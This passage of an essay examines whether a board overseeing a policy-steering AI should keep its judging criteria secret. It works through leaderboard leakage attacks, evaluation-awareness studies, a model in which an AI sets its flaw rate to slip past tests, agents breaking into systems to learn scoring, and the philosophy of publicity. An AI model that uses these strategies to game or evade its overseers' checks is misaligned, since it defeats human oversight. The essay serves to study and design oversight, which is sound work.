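The AI also learns about the criteria from every verdict. Suppose it has narrowed the possibilities down to 1,024 equally likely sets of criteria, and can each time choose behaviour that would pass under exactly half of the remaining sets. Either verdict then rules out half, leaving 512. The next verdict leaves 256, and after ten verdicts only one set remains.

No real AI would learn this efficiently from a board. If luck reversed one verdict in ten, each verdict would provide about 0.53 bits of information, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with both answers equally likely. The AI would then need about 19 verdicts instead of ten, even with the best strategy. It would also have to run the country's policy as a series of experiments and accept a bad verdict about half the time.

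There would also be far more than 1,024 possibilities. A board could choose 40 indicators from 200 plausible ones in about 2^140 ways. With one yes-or-no verdict a year, nobody could be sure of identifying the right list in less than 140 years. But some lists are much more likely than others, and the AI doesn't need the whole list to find a plan that scores well.

Real corrections usually reveal more than a yes or no. If the board narrowed the AI's role and explained that the country could not get out of a treaty, the AI would learn the criterion directly. If the board reported a pass or fail for each of the 40 indicators, it would give away up to 40 bits a year instead of one.

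The same arithmetic limits what the AI can do with its feedback. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) studies analysts who repeatedly check their results against the same hidden data. There are at most 2^k different messages of k bits, so an analyst who receives k bits of feedback can react in at most 2^k different ways. Suppose a hidden test has a one-in-a-million chance of badly overrating any particular AI that the evaluator chose in advance. After ten yes-or-no verdicts, the AI can have adapted in at most 1,024 ways, so the chance that the test badly overrates it is still at most about one in a thousand. After 20 verdicts, this upper limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

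Limiting feedback protects against scores that depend on which cases happen to be in the test, but it won't correct a trust survey that rewards persuasion in every case.

### Scoring 60% without any skill

Exact scores can leak much more information than yes-or-no verdicts. In machine learning competitions, people repeatedly submit answers to hidden questions and see how well they did. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes how someone who knows nothing about the subject can climb the rankings.

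Take a hidden test of 10,000 two-choice questions and a participant who submits 1,000 sets of random answers.

1. A random set gets 5,000 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × ¼) = 50 questions, or 0.5 percentage points.
2. If a set scores below half, the participant reverses every answer in it, which turns 49.6% into 50.4%. A random set typically misses 50% by √(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations, which is 0.4 points. After the reversals, the sets are therefore right about 50.4% of the time.
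3. For each question, the participant takes the majority answer of the 1,000 sets. On average 504 of the votes are right, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × ¼), or about 15.8. The majority is right unless the number of correct votes falls more than 4/15.8, or about 0.25, standard deviations below its average. On a bell curve, that makes it right about 60% of the time.

The combined answers score 60% on the hidden test and 50% on any other questions. With k guesses and n questions, the score is roughly

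1/2 + (1/π)√(k/n)

as long as k is much smaller than n. At 10,000 guesses the exact calculation gives 79%, and at 100,000 it gives over 99%. (Blum and Hardt's own version throws away the guesses that score below half instead of reversing them. It would reach about 57% here.)

Rounding scores to the nearest whole per cent would not help. About a third of the random sets would still round to 49% or less, or 51% or more, and those sets are the most informative.

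A board that issues one verdict a year gives out far fewer than 1,000 scores, but a developer that could score thousands of draft versions against the board's indicators might exploit the same leak.

### Reporting only clear improvements

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a participant's new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise, it repeats the previous best. In the version they designed for real competitions, the margin depends on how many answers have changed. On the 10,000-question test, someone who changed 100 answers would need a net gain of more than about 10 correct ones. A fresh set of random guesses would change about 5,000 answers, so it would need a net gain of more than about 71.

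The best of 1,000 random sets of answers will typically get only about 160 more questions right than half the total. The participant would therefore see perhaps two or three improvements instead of 1,000 separate scores, and would have almost no information for building a majority vote.

Blum and Hardt prove a more general guarantee for a version of the Ladder with a fixed margin. Whatever strategy the participant uses, the possible error grows only with the logarithm of the number of submissions. The guarantee is loose for a test of this size. After 1,000 submissions, the error could be as high as about 16 percentage points, which is more than the 10 points that random guessing gains without the Ladder. But after 100,000 submissions the limit is still only about 18 points, while random guessing without the Ladder would produce a nearly perfect score.

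Many copies of the same AI would weaken this protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that if one participant has several accounts, the number of hidden questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If 20 ministries used copies of one adviser and each copy received its own running score, the board would need about 20 times as much data.

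*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard* (2017) recommends judging contestants only on questions for which the organisers have never reported a score. A board could likewise give the AI feedback on some ministries and use only the others to decide its future role.

Less feedback makes it harder for an AI that is honestly trying to do well to improve. In competitions this effect seems small. When Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a contest on photo quality, the rankings barely changed. But contestants get a large set of solved examples, and they use the leaderboard mainly to check their progress. A steering AI with hidden criteria would have no solved examples, so the verdicts might be its main source of guidance. If officials gradually stopped understanding its advice, a board that followed the Ladder would keep repeating the AI's old best score, and the AI would have no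 reason to explain itself better.

### Noticing a test and knowing what it rewards

An AI that could not infer the criteria might also search for them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI agents that broke into another company's systems during a test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. A board that hid its criteria would need to protect them from the AI as well as from journalists and lobbyists.

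Most of the evidence on what current models work out concerns evaluation awareness, an AI's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Such an evaluation tests whether an AI behaves as its developers intend.

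Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, but it counts only conversations in which awareness of a test appeared to shape a choice the model made. Investigators identified these conversations using tools that read the model's internal states. The figure for three earlier models was between 32% and 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even whether it made the model behave better or worse.

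A model can notice a test and still misjudge what the test rewards. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six OpenAI models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. The test checked whether they respected warnings they came across during a task. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10 and 37 percentage points, even though one might expect a model to behave better when it suspects a test.

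The models' written reasoning suggests why. They mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of runs, but many misidentified the test's purpose. Some thought it checked whether they could resist malicious instructions planted in their material, which might make ignoring a warning look like the right answer. Models that guessed the purpose correctly succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 23% for those that made this wrong guess.

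Hsu and Arnesen then found by experiment that telling a model it was in a test made no significant difference to the results. Telling it what the test was for substantially improved the results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong. The experiment does not depend on the comparison with real use, which is only approximate.

A smaller experiment seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts models to cheat. When peralice added a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour, the model's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. However, the added line hinted at what the benchmark measured, so the model learned more than just that it was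 being tested. The result also comes from a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

A steering AI would already know that the board was always judging it, so noticing the test would matter little. The board could hope to hide only what it rewarded. The experiment by Hsu and Arnesen suggests that whether an AI knows this can greatly affect its behaviour, and that hiding a test's purpose can make behaviour worse. An AI that wrongly believed the board prized stability above all might advise against reforms that the board would have welcomed.

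Models may get better at guessing hidden criteria as they are trained. OpenAI reported in March 2026 that its model o3, before any safety training, reasoned more about how it would be graded or monitored as its training went on. The share of runs in which it recognised an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. It also considered a wider range of ideas about what the test would reward, but its rate of misbehaviour showed no clear overall change in the tests OpenAI examined most closely.

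Such figures may also be too low, because researchers often rely on what a model writes down. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic acknowledges in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

### Testing as a game

Kovařík and colleagues argue that evaluators should treat testing as a strategic game, in which the AI may choose its behaviour with the test in mind. This only requires the AI to act as if it were pursuing a goal, whether or not it is conscious or has real desires.

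They illustrate this with a company that runs 1,000 tests on a coding assistant and releases it only if it finds no deliberate security flaws. Customers then use the assistant 10,000 times. If a badly motivated assistant inserted flaws at a fixed rate of 1%, it would have less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of passing, so a pass would be very reassuring. But if it could tell tests from real use, it would behave perfectly in the tests and insert flaws afterwards, so the company would learn nothing about its motives from a pass.

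Now suppose it can't tell the difference. It has to choose one probability p of inserting a flaw, and it expects to insert

(1 − p)^1000 × 10,000p

flaws in real use. This is highest when p is about 1 in 1,000. The assistant then passes about 37% of the time, and inserts about 10 flaws on average if it does. The tests catch it more often than not, and fear of the tests makes it behave well nearly all the time even when it gets through.

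Occasional clues can undo much of this. If real use often contains an unmistakable sign that it is real, the assistant can behave perfectly until it sees one, and the company could run a million tests without learning anything more.

The board in the 40-indicator example has no separate testing phase, but it measures only some decisions. An AI that could tell which ones counted could behave well on those alone. Otherwise, it would have to take some care with all of them. The figures from the coding example would not apply here, because the company in that example recognises every flaw and rejects the assistant after a single one, whereas a board could rarely be sure that bad advice was deliberate. Kovařík and colleagues add a version in which the AI can do harm that the evaluator never recognises, and in that version even perfectly realistic tests cannot stop it.

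### Should safety depend on an AI's ignorance?

Kovařík and colleagues conclude that evaluators should plan for an AI that adjusts its behaviour to pass, unless they have compelling evidence that it can't. An earlier research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to make very capable AI safe, includes the similar principle that safety should not rest on an AI's ignorance of a fact it could discover.

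The principle is appealing because this kind of protection weakens as AI becomes more capable, which is when people need it most. The failure could also go unnoticed. An AI that had worked out the 40 indicators and wanted good scores would have no reason to tell the board, which would see only improving scores.

One reply is that the criteria, like exam questions, may need to stay secret only until the assessment is over. If the AI works out in March which officials the board examined in January, it can't go back and teach them. This reply is much weaker for a treaty, because the AI could keep influencing the treaty's effects for years while advising on how to carry it out. Knowing last year's indicators would also help the AI guess next year's.

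Another reply is that an AI can discover a lot and still guess wrong, and that it loses out when it does. In the earlier example, the AI lost 10 units by choosing persuasion and gained 100 if the board counted trust, while better decisions gave a guaranteed net gain of 40. An AI that was 80% sure the board counted trust would choose persuasion, with an expected gain of 70. But suppose the board treated a failed attempt as manipulation and narrowed the AI's role, a loss to the AI of 200. The expected gain from persuasion would then be 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 − 10 = 30, less than the 40 from better decisions.

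Imperfect secrecy can therefore work if the penalty for failed gaming is heavy enough. But a heavy penalty also deters an honest AI from good actions when it isn't sure how the board will judge them, just as the threat of failing kept banks away from good assets.

The most convincing reply is to choose what to inspect at random after the AI has given its advice. The AI cannot deduce the result of a random choice that has not yet been made, so MIRI's principle does not apply.

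The AI must not be able to predict or influence the draw, so the board can't choose the files with software that the AI maintains. Even then, the AI could predict what the draw will never include. If auditors never look at decisions by local councils, for example, it can be careless about those without being caught. And although a board can pick files at random, it could hardly decide at random each year whether reversibility matters.

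## What does the public lose if the criteria are hidden?

A board that concealed its criteria would be asking the public for far more trust than auditors do when they pick files at random, because auditors can still tell everyone what they are looking for. An AI would shape the laws people lived under, and only the small group judging it would know the standards they used.

Philosophers and lawyers have long argued over whether people in power may act on principles they conceal. Most were thinking about moral principles or laws, and few about measurements. The difference matters for the 40-indicator example because someone can consistently object to secret criteria and accept secret indicators.

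### The case for openness

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant held that a political action affecting other people's rights is wrong if its maxim (the general principle on which someone acts) is "incompatible with publicity". One of his examples is a large state that plans to absorb a small one that divides its territory. If the large state announced this policy, small states would unite against it, which Kant took as a sign that the policy was unjust. A maxim that passes this test may still be wrong.

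The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) notes that a policy can fail when made public without being unjust. For example, a police raid on the mafia would fail if the police announced its date. The police could, however, publish a more general maxim, that they may keep the dates of raids secret, without undermining the raids. But people can also get bad policies past the publicity test by describing them in general enough terms. The philosopher David Luban suggests that a policy's failure under publicity should count against it only if whatever makes it fail has some moral justification.

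Luban's suggestion applies well to the board's problem. If publishing an indicator would make it useless because the AI would game it, that is no evidence that the indicator is unjust. But if the board could not publish a criterion because citizens would have good reason to reject it, the board should not use it.

Jeremy Bentham wanted to keep exam topics from candidates for the civil service, but he wanted the public to see nearly everything that officials did. He thought representatives had private interests and enough power to pursue them at everyone else's expense. *Your Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, quotes his view that "Without publicity, all other checks are fruitless". He generally favoured secret ballots, though, because powerful people could put pressure on voters whose choices were known. By that reasoning, the public should be able to see what the board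 does, because the board holds power.

John Stuart Mill thought openness would help even if the public judged badly, because people who expect to have to explain their actions will avoid those that nobody could decently defend.

The legal scholar Lon Fuller listed publication as one of the conditions rules must meet to be law at all. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he accepted that few people read statutes, but observed that many others follow the example of those who do. He also argued that people cannot criticise a law they have not seen, or tell when officials are ignoring it. Kogelmann's *Publicity and the Rule of Law* (2021) reports that nearly all legal theorists treat publicity as a key part of the rule of law. Fuller did allow exceptions, and thought a legislature might sometimes have to hide the details of its spending on a new weapon.

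One of Fuller's reasons does not apply to the board. Citizens need to know the criminal law so that they can obey it, but the board's criteria bind the AI, not citizens. Fuller's other two reasons apply in full. If nobody outside the board knows the criteria, nobody outside it can object that they are bad or that the board is disregarding them.

John Rawls thought a principle of justice should not depend on people's ignorance of it to succeed. He thought publishing it was not enough, because people should also be able to find out what it demands and see roughly how far others comply, and everyone should know that everyone else knows it. His defenders argue that people can freely accept the constraints they live under only if they understand them, and that they will support institutions for longer if they can see that those institutions are just.

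Of these arguments, Rawls's comes closest to covering measurements. He preferred to judge a society by how it distributes things like rights and income rather than welfare, partly because citizens can't measure welfare accurately. On that view, if the board announced that large decisions should stay reversible, citizens would also need some way to tell whether those decisions were reversible.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that people can act justly without a precise public standard. In wartime Britain, everyone was expected to "do his bit", though nobody could have said exactly how much sacrifice that required. Cohen thought a good-faith effort was enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that a public standard matters more when the sacrifices are large compared with the benefits, since some people may otherwise give up more than their share. Good faith is also easier to recognise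 in a neighbour than in an AI or a closed committee.

### The case for secret morality

The most famous argument for secrecy comes from Henry Sidgwick, a utilitarian, who held that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness. He saw that a lie might sometimes do this, but that if everyone learned that lying was sometimes right, the general feeling against it would fade and people would lie too often. *Utilitarianism as an esoteric doctrine* reprints the passage in which he concluded that secrecy could make it right to do something that would be wrong "in the face of the world". He added that utilitarians should keep this conclusion fairly secret too.

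Bernard Williams objected to an elite ruling by a theory it doesn't trust its subjects to hold. He called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of colonial governors.

*Secrecy in consequentialism*, by de Lazari-Radek and Singer, defends Sidgwick by arguing that if consequences determine what is right, and secrecy changes the consequences, then secrecy can sometimes make an action right. Brad Hooker, whose theory judges moral rules by the consequences of people generally accepting them, replied in *Publicity in morality* (2010) that moral rules must be suitable for people to teach, acknowledge openly and use to justify themselves to one another. De Lazari-Radek and Singer answer that Hooker's theory also tells people to prevent disasters, which might require secrecy.

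Their disagreement matters less in practice than it may seem. Hooker notes that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept strong reasons to support openness in ethics and to avoid secret morality in most circumstances. They defend rare exceptions, whereas a board that concealed its criteria would do so every year as a matter of policy.

Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, attacks the idea that a moral theory must be fit for everyone to believe. He distinguishes three versions of this condition:

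- The weakest rejects a theory if it could ever require everyone not to believe it.
- A stricter one rejects a theory if it could ever require even one person not to believe it.
- Rawls's version also requires that people be able to acknowledge the theory openly to one another.

Eggleston argues that even the weakest version of the condition begs the question. It assumes that people are wrong to judge the spreading of a theory by its consequences, but someone who judges every action by its consequences will judge that one the same way. He also argues that the condition is too demanding. A person might be able to prevent a disaster only by doing something that makes everyone stop believing theory T. If T requires people to prevent disasters when they can do so with little sacrifice, it requires this person to end belief in T. Ordinary morality fails the condition for this reason, and Eggleston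 argues that Kant's theory fails it in a similar case.

These are good arguments about what can make a moral theory true. They don't show that a government may hide its standards. A theory can be true even if nobody believes it, but a board's authority to set standards for a whole country depends partly on how it got that authority and whether anyone can take it away.

### What openness costs

In *Secret Government*, the philosopher Brian Kogelmann argues that many defences of transparency in government are weak, and that even the good ones are matched by equally serious drawbacks. In the chapter *Government House Moral Theory* (2021), he looks in Williams's work for an argument that officials must never hide the real reasons for their policies, and finds none that succeeds.

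Some of the drawbacks of openness are well documented. James Madison said that meeting in secret let members of the US Constitutional Convention change their minds, whereas they would have felt bound to stick to positions they had taken in public. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a study of central banks by Ellen Meade and David Stasavage, who found that expert advisers were less willing to disagree when their discussions were public. Notre Dame News' *Research shows government transparency benefits special interest groups, not citizenry* reports that open meetings in US state governments did not make citizens better informed, but changed how politicians bargained.

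Most of this evidence concerns discussions. It gives the board a good reason to debate in private whether reversibility should count three times as much as reported trust, but much less reason to hide its decision, since the delegates in Madison's example published their constitution when they had finished.

The finding on open meetings is a stronger objection to publishing the criteria, because most citizens would probably ignore a list of 40 indicators too. But publication could help them if a few journalists, academics and opposition politicians read the list closely. It would also help lobbyists, who might read it more closely than anyone.

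### What the arguments would require of the board

None of these writers was thinking about a steering AI, so the last column of this table is an inference from their arguments.

| Argument | What it mainly concerns | What it would mean for the board |
|---|---|---|
| Kant | Principles | It may hide which files it audits if it can openly defend the policy of hiding them |
| Bentham | The conduct of officials | It should publish its decisions and the reasons for them |
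| Fuller | Rules | It should publish the rule that says when it will narrow the AI's role |
| Rawls | Principles and rules, and whether people can verify them | It should publish its criteria and enough measurements to check them |
| Sidgwick, de Lazari-Radek and Singer | Principles and actions | It may hide even its criteria if that really does more good |
| Eggleston | Moral theories | Nothing directly |
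| Kogelmann | The reasons and discussions of officials | It may meet in private, and perhaps keep some of its reasons to itself |

The case for publishing the criteria is unusually strong because nobody could opt out of the AI's influence. A person who dislikes a bank's lending rules can try another bank, but everyone in a country lives with its treaties and taxes. The criteria would also settle questions on which citizens reasonably disagree, such as how much stability to give up to keep options open.

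Hidden criteria could shape policy without anyone having voted for them. Suppose the board privately gives stability a very high weight. After a few unfavorable verdicts, the AI learns to stop recommending changes to the voting system. Citizens who want electoral reform see only that the AI, a widely respected adviser, never supports it. They may blame the AI or decide that their idea is bad, when the real obstacle is the weight on stability, which they can't campaign to change because they don't know it exists.

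A defender of secrecy can answer that a published standard protects nobody once the AI has learned to defeat it. Suppose 60% of large decisions are reversible, and the board publishes the indicator it uses to measure this. The AI then has ministers put a repeal clause in every law, which raises the official figure to 90% without making more decisions reversible. Citizens can check the calculation and debate the target, but they know less about their country than before. If the indicator were secret and the AI had not guessed it, the board would still see 60% and could act on it.

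This is a strong argument for hiding an indicator that the AI could easily fake, but a much weaker one for hiding the criterion. A capable AI could probably work out the criterion anyway, so concealing it would mainly keep it from citizens. The AI might then have a better idea of the board's values than any voter did.

Citizens can also consent to secrecy without knowing the secret. In the United States, an agency may sometimes refuse to say whether a document exists, because even a yes or no would reveal something sensitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that people could accept such a rule if they had publicly debated the grounds for refusing and someone checked how officials used them. A parliament could similarly authorise the board to hide certain measurements, but it would then be less able to find mistakes and would have to trust the people keeping the secret.

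### Secrecy as cover for the overseers

In 2026, Cofone and Strandburg, the legal scholars who had argued that gaming is possible in fewer cases than decision-makers suggest, described secrecy as a principal-agent problem. Such a problem arises when someone acts on behalf of others, knows more than they do and has different interests. In their analysis, the public is the principal, and the agents are the agencies and companies that design or use automated decision systems.

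These agents may design a poor system because a better one would cost them money and the people it misjudges bear most of the harm. They may then resist disclosure because it would reveal what they had done. An agency is unlikely to say that it wants secrecy to hide its neglect, but it can easily say that disclosure would let people game the system, which might be true.

Agents may also work hardest to avoid the errors that would embarrass them. Officials get blamed when a court releases a defendant who then commits a crime, but few people notice when a court keeps someone in jail needlessly. A board might likewise punish the AI severely for recommending a treaty that went wrong and never ask about the good treaties the AI had been too cautious to recommend.

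Cofone and Strandburg propose that organisations start by disclosing their error profile, meaning how often a system wrongly gives people a benefit and how often it wrongly refuses one, both overall and for each social group. In one of their examples, a system is wrong 10% of the time overall, but 3% of the time for one group and 35% for another. (This is possible if the first group makes up about 78% of the people.) If the organisation published only the overall rate, the public would not know how often the system is wrong about the second group.

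Whether to disclose a system's details depends on its errors. A system that makes very few is usually hard to game, so publishing its details does little harm. One that makes a great many is hardly worth protecting, and publication may lead someone to build a better one. The hardest cases lie in between, and Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret system is sometimes the best available. But if the errors lean heavily in one direction or fall mainly on one group, Cofone and Strandburg would presume the organisation should disclose more unless it can justify the pattern. They treat an organisation's failure to work out its error rates as a warning sign in itself.

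The board could apply this to individual indicators. Suppose independent reviewers study 200 past decisions in depth and find that 100 were reversible and 100 were not. The board had correctly labelled 95 of the reversible decisions, but had also labelled 40 of the irreversible ones as reversible, so most of its mistakes made the AI look better than it should have. Suppose also that half of the irreversible decisions were priorities of the governing party, and that the board mislabelled 35 of those and 5 of the rest. It was then wrong about 70% of the governing party's irreversible decisions and 10% of the others. The board should have to explain this difference, even though the explanation might be innocent.

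The method works less well for the board's overall verdicts, because the board issues only one a year and nobody knows what the right verdict would have been. Cofone and Strandburg also say that publishing error rates poses no risk of gaming, but that is less certain with a steering AI. If an AI read that the board had missed 40% of irreversible decisions, it would know that this indicator was worth exploiting, though not how to exploit it. The board should probably publish the figure anyway, because doing so would put pressure on it to fix the indicator.

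Hidden criteria could let overseers abuse their power as well as conceal their mistakes. Suppose ministers appoint the board's members, and the board quietly gives the AI credit whenever the governing party becomes more popular. The AI learns from the verdicts to recommend tax cuts before elections and schedule painful reforms for afterwards, without any minister giving it an improper order. The board could also wait for the results and then choose the weights or pass mark that gave the verdict it preferred.

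This would be a serious failure for a society that aimed at viatopia, because a small group would have gained lasting influence over the country's direction and no one could prove it. If the weights were published, the board could still announce one formula and use another, but it would have to lie, and outsiders with access to the data could recalculate the verdict. The banks similarly complained that they could not challenge the Federal Reserve's secret models without seeing them.

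It is less clear that openness improves people's motives. The political theorist Jon Elster argued that politicians who speak in public have to appeal to the common good, and may come to believe what they say. But the political scientist Daniel Naurin found that industry lobbyists in the European Union referred more to their own interests in public than in private. The main reason to expose the overseers to public scrutiny is therefore to catch or deter misconduct.

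### Openness and legitimate authority

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) examines when disclosure helps people govern AI. It rates six arrangements on six requirements from political theory. The arrangements range from US courts' use of software that predicts reoffending to the voluntary safety commitments of leading AI companies. Two of the requirements, legitimacy and non-domination, bear directly on secret criteria. An arrangement is legitimate if it justifies its decisions with reasons that the people bound by those decisions could accept, and it avoids domination if those people can challenge and overturn decisions that affect them.

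Disclosure works well when the system is simple and the only obstacle is a company's trade secrets, as with the sentencing software. Rost argues that disclosure is not enough when the AI detects that it is being evaluated and changes its behaviour, or when the organisation under scrutiny writes the standards, runs the tests and interprets the results, which leaves no independent overseer to use the information.

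None of the six arrangements earned the top rating for legitimacy or for avoiding domination. Ratings for corrigibility, the ability to correct or stop a system, ranged from strong to failing and seemed to depend more on the quality of the institution's design. Rost suggests that corrigibility differs from the other two because a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works, while people cannot properly assess or contest reasoning they cannot follow.

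Rost made all the ratings himself and presents the patterns as hypotheses. The most capable AI systems in his sample also had the weakest institutions, so he cannot tell whether capability or weak institutions caused the problems. He says that without the voluntary commitments, the remaining cases would not support even a hypothesis that strain grows with capability.

His analysis gives the board a reason to hide its criteria and a reason to publish them. An AI that knows the criteria may adapt to them, but legitimacy requires reasons that citizens can see. The criteria are information about the board, and citizens could understand them even if full access to the AI's internal workings would not let them predict what it will do. For example, they could understand a statement that the board values reversibility three times as much as trust. If they don't have that statement, it is because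 the board chose to withhold it, as a company does with its trade secrets.

### Public principles and a concealed framework

OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave, and reorganised it in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Anyone can read it and object, for example, that it gives too much weight to following instructions. But it is much closer to a list of criteria than to a list of indicators, so it does not show people how well the models meet OpenAI's aims.

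The US government has been less open about its own role. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading AI models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An analysis published by Lawfare in October called the result a licensing system in practice. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information on the testing framework.

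A government can have good reasons to hide some of its tests, such as questions about how to carry out a cyberattack, but keeping the framework itself secret is much harder to justify. If officials can in effect block a product, the company needs to know what they require, and the public needs to know whether they are treating every company alike. The Contrarian's *Sunshine Week* quotes a recent ruling in which a US appeals court described a democratic "antipathy" to secret law. A voluntary framework may not count as law, but Fuller's concerns still apply if companies cannot safely ignore it.

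### If the AI shapes what people think of the criteria

The case for making the criteria public assumes that people can judge for themselves what they read. An AI that steers society might explain the criteria to schoolchildren, summarise them for journalists and answer citizens' questions about them. If 80% of the public then approved of the criteria, it would be unclear how much that proved, because the AI could have shaped their views.

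In his later political writing, Williams argued that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the power they are supposed to be judging produced that acceptance. By this standard, the 80% would be weak evidence of consent, even if every respondent was sincere. Rawls's hope that citizens would know they shared the same principles faces the same problem, since an AI could create agreement as well as reveal it. Kogelmann's *Mutual Knowledge of Justice* (2021) finds such knowledge hard to achieve even without this problem.

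Publishing the criteria would keep more of its value as a way to find errors. If the board's definition classifies a treaty as reversible when governments may leave it only during its first five years, one careful lawyer can spot the problem and anyone can confirm it by reading the treaty, even if the AI has persuaded most people that the definition is sound. But someone has to look, and perhaps no one would if all the lawyers asked the same AI to check the definition for them.

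The board could look for signs that the AI was shaping opinion by comparing people who rely heavily on it with similar people who rarely use it. If 80% of the heavy users approved of the criteria and only 50% of the others did, the board would have good reason to fund critics who work without the AI and to give their objections a public hearing. The gap would not prove manipulation, because people who already trusted the board might also be more willing to use its AI.

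If the criteria were hidden, the AI could still affect how much citizens trusted the board, and they would have no copy of the criteria to compare with what the AI told them.

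## Which parts could be published and which held back?

A board could publish some parts of its scheme and hold back others, or show the same text to different people at different times. At least five such arrangements seem worth considering. Each keeps something from the AI but requires the public to trust somebody.

### Publish the criteria and hide the measurements

The board could announce that large decisions should stay reversible, explain why, and say how much reversibility matters compared with citizens' trust. It would keep the formula, the pass mark and the data sources secret. Citizens could then challenge the aims, and it would be harder for the AI to tailor its advice to the formula.

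Criminal law sometimes works similarly. Dan-Cohen's *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984) distinguishes rules for how the public should behave from rules for how officials should decide cases. He takes the distinction from Bentham, who pointed out that a ban on stealing and an order to judges to hang convicted thieves are separate laws, addressed to different people. Bentham thought the order implied the ban, so one text could convey both. Dan-Cohen argues that the two kinds of rule can differ, sometimes for good reasons.

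He imagines the public and the officials in two soundproof rooms, which he calls "acoustic separation". Suppose someone commits a crime under threat. Excusing him may weaken the law's message that people should resist such threats, but punishing him seems unfair if the judge might have given in too. With soundproof rooms, lawmakers could tell the public only that the act is a crime, and tell judges not to punish people who did it under duress. The law would keep its full deterrent effect and still be merciful. In the real world, people can find out about the defence of duress, and some may give in more readily because of it.

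Dan-Cohen thinks real societies have partial separation, since some legal messages reach officials more reliably than the public. He does not endorse exploiting this separation, but he concludes that it is compatible with the rule of law, although it leaves moral dilemmas that the law cannot escape.

In the 40-indicator example, a criterion resembles a rule of conduct for the AI, and an indicator resembles a rule of decision for the auditors. But the AI can learn both kinds of rule. It reads the court judgments and audit reports that most citizens never open, and if it helps ministries answer the auditors' questions, it sees what the auditors ask for. Dan-Cohen admits in a footnote that even his imaginary public might guess the officials' rules from the pattern of their decisions. A steering AI could guess the indicators from the board's verdicts in the same way.

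The same footnote raises the problem of people who move between the rooms, and the possibility of a device at each entrance that would make them forget what they had heard. Something like this is possible with AI, because auditors could use a separate copy whose records never reached the adviser. But the protection would fail if the developer trained the next version of the adviser on the auditors' conversations.

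Hiding leniency helps in the duress case because people who expect punishment try harder to obey the law. But an AI that expected a harsher test than the board intended might become overcautious, like the banks that avoided good assets. The board should therefore probably say how lenient it means to be, even if it hides the formula.

Publishing the criterion has another advantage, based on a point by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that Dan-Cohen discusses. A fine and a tax may cost the same, but only the fine implies that someone has broken a rule. If an AI knew only that it would lose part of its role when the share of reversible decisions fell below 70%, it might decide that letting the share fall was worth the loss. It can learn from the published criterion that the board considers the fall itself bad, although an AI that pursues only its score may ignore this.

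The public has to trust that the hidden indicators measure the published criteria. Esposito and Zhang argue that companies have more reason to influence a test as its scores become more important to them. They suspect that companies do this less by getting the weights changed than by influencing which questions are included or retired. Ministers or the AI's developer could likewise press the board to adopt a flattering definition of reversibility, and nobody outside would see it. The board could reveal some of this pressure by publishing who proposed each indicator and when it last changed.

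### Publish every indicator and draw a few at random

The board could instead publish all 40 indicators, wait until the AI had finished its work for the year, and then draw 8 to decide the verdict.

For the US citizenship test, USCIS's *128 Civics Questions and Answers (2025 version)* (2025) gives applicants every civics question and answer in advance, but they don't know which questions they will be asked. An immigration officer asks up to 20, and applicants need 12 correct answers to pass. The questions are chosen at random, according to an official announcement quoted in the Center for Immigration Studies' *USCIS Updates the Naturalization Civics Test — Again*. An applicant who had learned only half of the answers would pass about 23% of the time. Publishing the questions does little harm, because applicants prepare for them by learning the material.

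Suppose the AI neglects 5 of the 40 indicators. The chance that the first draw misses all five is 35/40. If it does, the chance that the second draw also misses them is 34/39, and so on. The chance that all eight draws miss them is

(35/40) × (34/39) × (33/38) × … × (28/33) ≈ 0.31

so the chance that the board draws at least one neglected indicator is about 69%. The table shows how this changes.

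| Indicators drawn | If the AI neglects 1 | If it neglects 5 | If it neglects 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 43% | 70% |
| 8 | 20% | 69% | 92% |
| 16 | 40% | 94% | Over 99% |

Repeating the draw helps about as much as enlarging it. If the AI neglected the same five indicators every year and the board drew eight indicators each year, the chance of drawing at least one of the neglected ones would be about 91% over two years and 97% over three.

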